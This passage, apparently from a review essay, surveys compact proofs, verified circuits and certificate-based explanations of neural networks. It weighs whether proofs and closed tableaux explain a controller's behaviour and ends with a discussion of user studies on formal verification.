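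Across the strategies, shorter proofs tended to leave fewer dimensions unexplained. Among proofs that replace the attention pattern with a simple approximation, the bound was usually tighter for models that fit the approximation better. The researchers conclude that short proofs seem both to require and to provide understanding. The evidence that they require it is stronger, because the researchers understood the mechanism before they wrote the proofs and say the proofs led to no qualitatively new insights.

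### What carries over to closed tableaux

A bound of 95% is much weaker than a closed tableau. The cubic proof leaves about 790,000 sequences unproved on average, although a typical model is wrong on only about 13,000. In tableau terms, the proof closes the branches for most inputs and leaves the others undecided. A controller that reads real numbers cannot be checked by running every input instead.

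Prior knowledge plays the same role in controller certificates as in proofs used as explanations. An engineer who knows why a controller works can supply a lemma that replaces many cases, and the checker tests that lemma like any other.

The main obstacle, which Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless error, carries over too. Even a good description of a mechanism differs slightly from the real weights, and the differences look like noise. If 10,000 errors of size 0.01 have random signs, their sum is typically about 1, but a proof that uses no information about the signs has to allow for 100. When the researchers separately approximated each of the matrices that determine attention, the bound on the combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the proof worthless.

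The same problem arises when a verifier's bounds are too loose to close a leaf and it has to split further. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case bounds with estimates of what typically happens. That would avoid the problem, but the result would no longer be a certificate that rules out every violation.

### Proofs that test a description

Later work has mainly used compact proofs to judge descriptions of mechanisms. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) studies networks that take two reorderings of five objects and output the result of doing one after the other. Two earlier groups had published different accounts of how such networks work.

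The researchers proposed a third account and turned it into a proof. Their program builds an idealised network that follows the account exactly and calculates the margin by which it scores the correct answer above the others. The program then bounds the difference between the idealised network's scores and the real network's. Wherever the margin is larger than this bound, the real network must also give the correct answer.

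They tried this on 100 networks. The program took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for running all 14,400 inputs. For 45 networks it proved an accuracy of at least 95%, but for about half it proved nothing. Many of these failures exposed gaps in the researchers' understanding, because the networks departed from the proposed account. Some, for example, lacked expected neurons.

A proof based on one of the earlier accounts gave a bound of 0% for every network. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues treat this as only weak evidence against the account, since they may have translated it into a needlessly pessimistic proof. Although a tight bound is strong evidence for an account, a useless bound may result from a flaw in either the account or the proof.

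Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, gave a similar account of networks that add numbers modulo 59. Each ReLU neuron contributes something like the area of a thin rectangle under a curve, so the layer approximates an integral. They used this description to derive useful bounds on the layer's error without running it on every input.

In all of this work, people had to write a new proof for each kind of model. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) tries to automate the proof writing with a crosscoder, a second network that learns to describe the activity in many layers as a combination of a few features. The method can in principle turn any crosscoder into a proof. For a language model with 33 million parameters, the bounds were informative within a single layer but worthless for the whole model, because errors accumulate.

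### Verified descriptions of a mechanism

A verifier can also test a mechanism directly. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) look for circuits, small parts of a network that reproduce its behavior. Their program removes one component at a time by setting its output to a constant. It then uses alpha-beta-CROWN to check whether any input in a region makes the circuit's output differ from the full network's by more than a tolerance. If the result is UNSAT, no such input exists, and the program leaves the component out.

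On the taxiing task, this took 180 seconds and produced circuits that stayed within the tolerance throughout the region, with 6.8 filters on average. The usual method, which tests only sampled inputs, took 0.01 seconds and found circuits averaging 5.8 filters, but only 9.5% of them stayed within the tolerance throughout the region.

Deletion is less reliable for circuits than for unsatisfiable cores. If one component adds a signal and another cancels it, removing either one changes the output but removing both does not, so a program that removes components one at a time will keep both. Hadad and colleagues identify conditions under which this cannot happen. Even a minimal verified circuit shows only which components are enough, and somebody still has to work out what they compute.

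Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, examine a common way of interpreting language models, in which researchers train a simpler network to imitate one layer and attach a readable label to each of its features. When Ladner and Althoff replaced a single word with a synonym, the 20 most active features often changed. In the worst layer, the original and reworded texts shared between 27% and 70% of these features, depending on the model and the type of imitation. Some of this instability comes from the language model itself, since GPT-2 changed its next-word prediction for 21% of these small rewordings.

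A verifier then bounded how far the imitation can depart from the real layer. Training that took this bound into account reduced it by about 90% in one layer of GPT-2, but the verifier could still guarantee only two or three of the top 20 features. Readable labels can therefore be a less reliable guide to the mechanism than they appear.

### Does a closed tableau explain?

The case that a tableau explains a controller's behaviour rests on the tableau's detail. Each leaf identifies the exact equations and limits that contradict each other, and an open branch gives a concrete failure that an engineer can replay. A core can also reveal, as no test would, that a property holds whatever a sensor reports. This is so when no leaf or lemma uses the limits on that sensor's reading, and the engineer can then stop worrying about the sensor's faults.

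One objection to using these proofs as explanations is their size. The ACAS Xu proofs of 2022 averaged about 13,000 leaves, so a person who spent ten seconds on each leaf would need about 36 hours to read one proof. The leaves refer to numbered neurons, which usually have no meaning for the reader. The solver orders the splits by how quickly they are likely to close branches, not by their importance to the controller's behavior. Since a property has many closed tableaux, any one of them may also include irrelevant facts, as the three-leaf tree does with the input range.

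*Ken Kunen* (2011), an account of the mathematician's work in algebra, describes computer proofs as usually "not conceptual", especially when they consist of long chains of equations. Kunen argued that people who use automated provers should look for a version of the proof that humans can understand whenever that is reasonable, as he and Joan Hart did by studying the prover's output.

The same approach could work for controllers, but it changes the proof. In the car example, the invariant d > v²/10 explains why the car does not crash, because it means the car always has room to stop. The tree that verifies the network against this condition may have thousands of leaves, but nobody needs to read them.

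The critics are therefore right about raw proof trees, which give a machine-checkable reason and little else. The supporters' argument works better for cores and lemmas, if these refer to quantities the engineer understands. But even these describe the mechanism only if someone has already found it, as in the work on compact proofs.

### Tests with people

Experiments are needed to find out whether people understand more after seeing a proof. *A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation* (2023) surveyed automotive engineers at Bosch, who found formal notation and verification results hard to interpret. They were still interested in using formal methods and believed they could make systems safer. *Exploring Usable Security to Improve the Impact of Formal Verification* (Carreira, Mendes et al., 2021) reported that there had been no human-centred studies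 of how formal verification affects people's use of software.

Other experiments use tasks closer to checking. Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, asked people whether an output was consistent with an input and an explanation, and measured which kinds of complexity slowed them down most. *Explorable Proofs* (2026) compares interactive versions of written mathematical proofs with ordinary versions accompanied by a chatbot. Participants answer questions about how steps depend on each other and whether a premise is necessary.

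None of these experiments uses a proof tree from a neural network verifier, and studies that do are hard to find. The questions in *Explorable Proofs* would suit such a study. Engineers could study a certificate and then identify which sensor limits are needed for the property to hold, or predict what the controller does in a new state. Comparing their answers with those of engineers who saw only the word "UNSAT" would show whether they had learned anything about the controller from the certificate.
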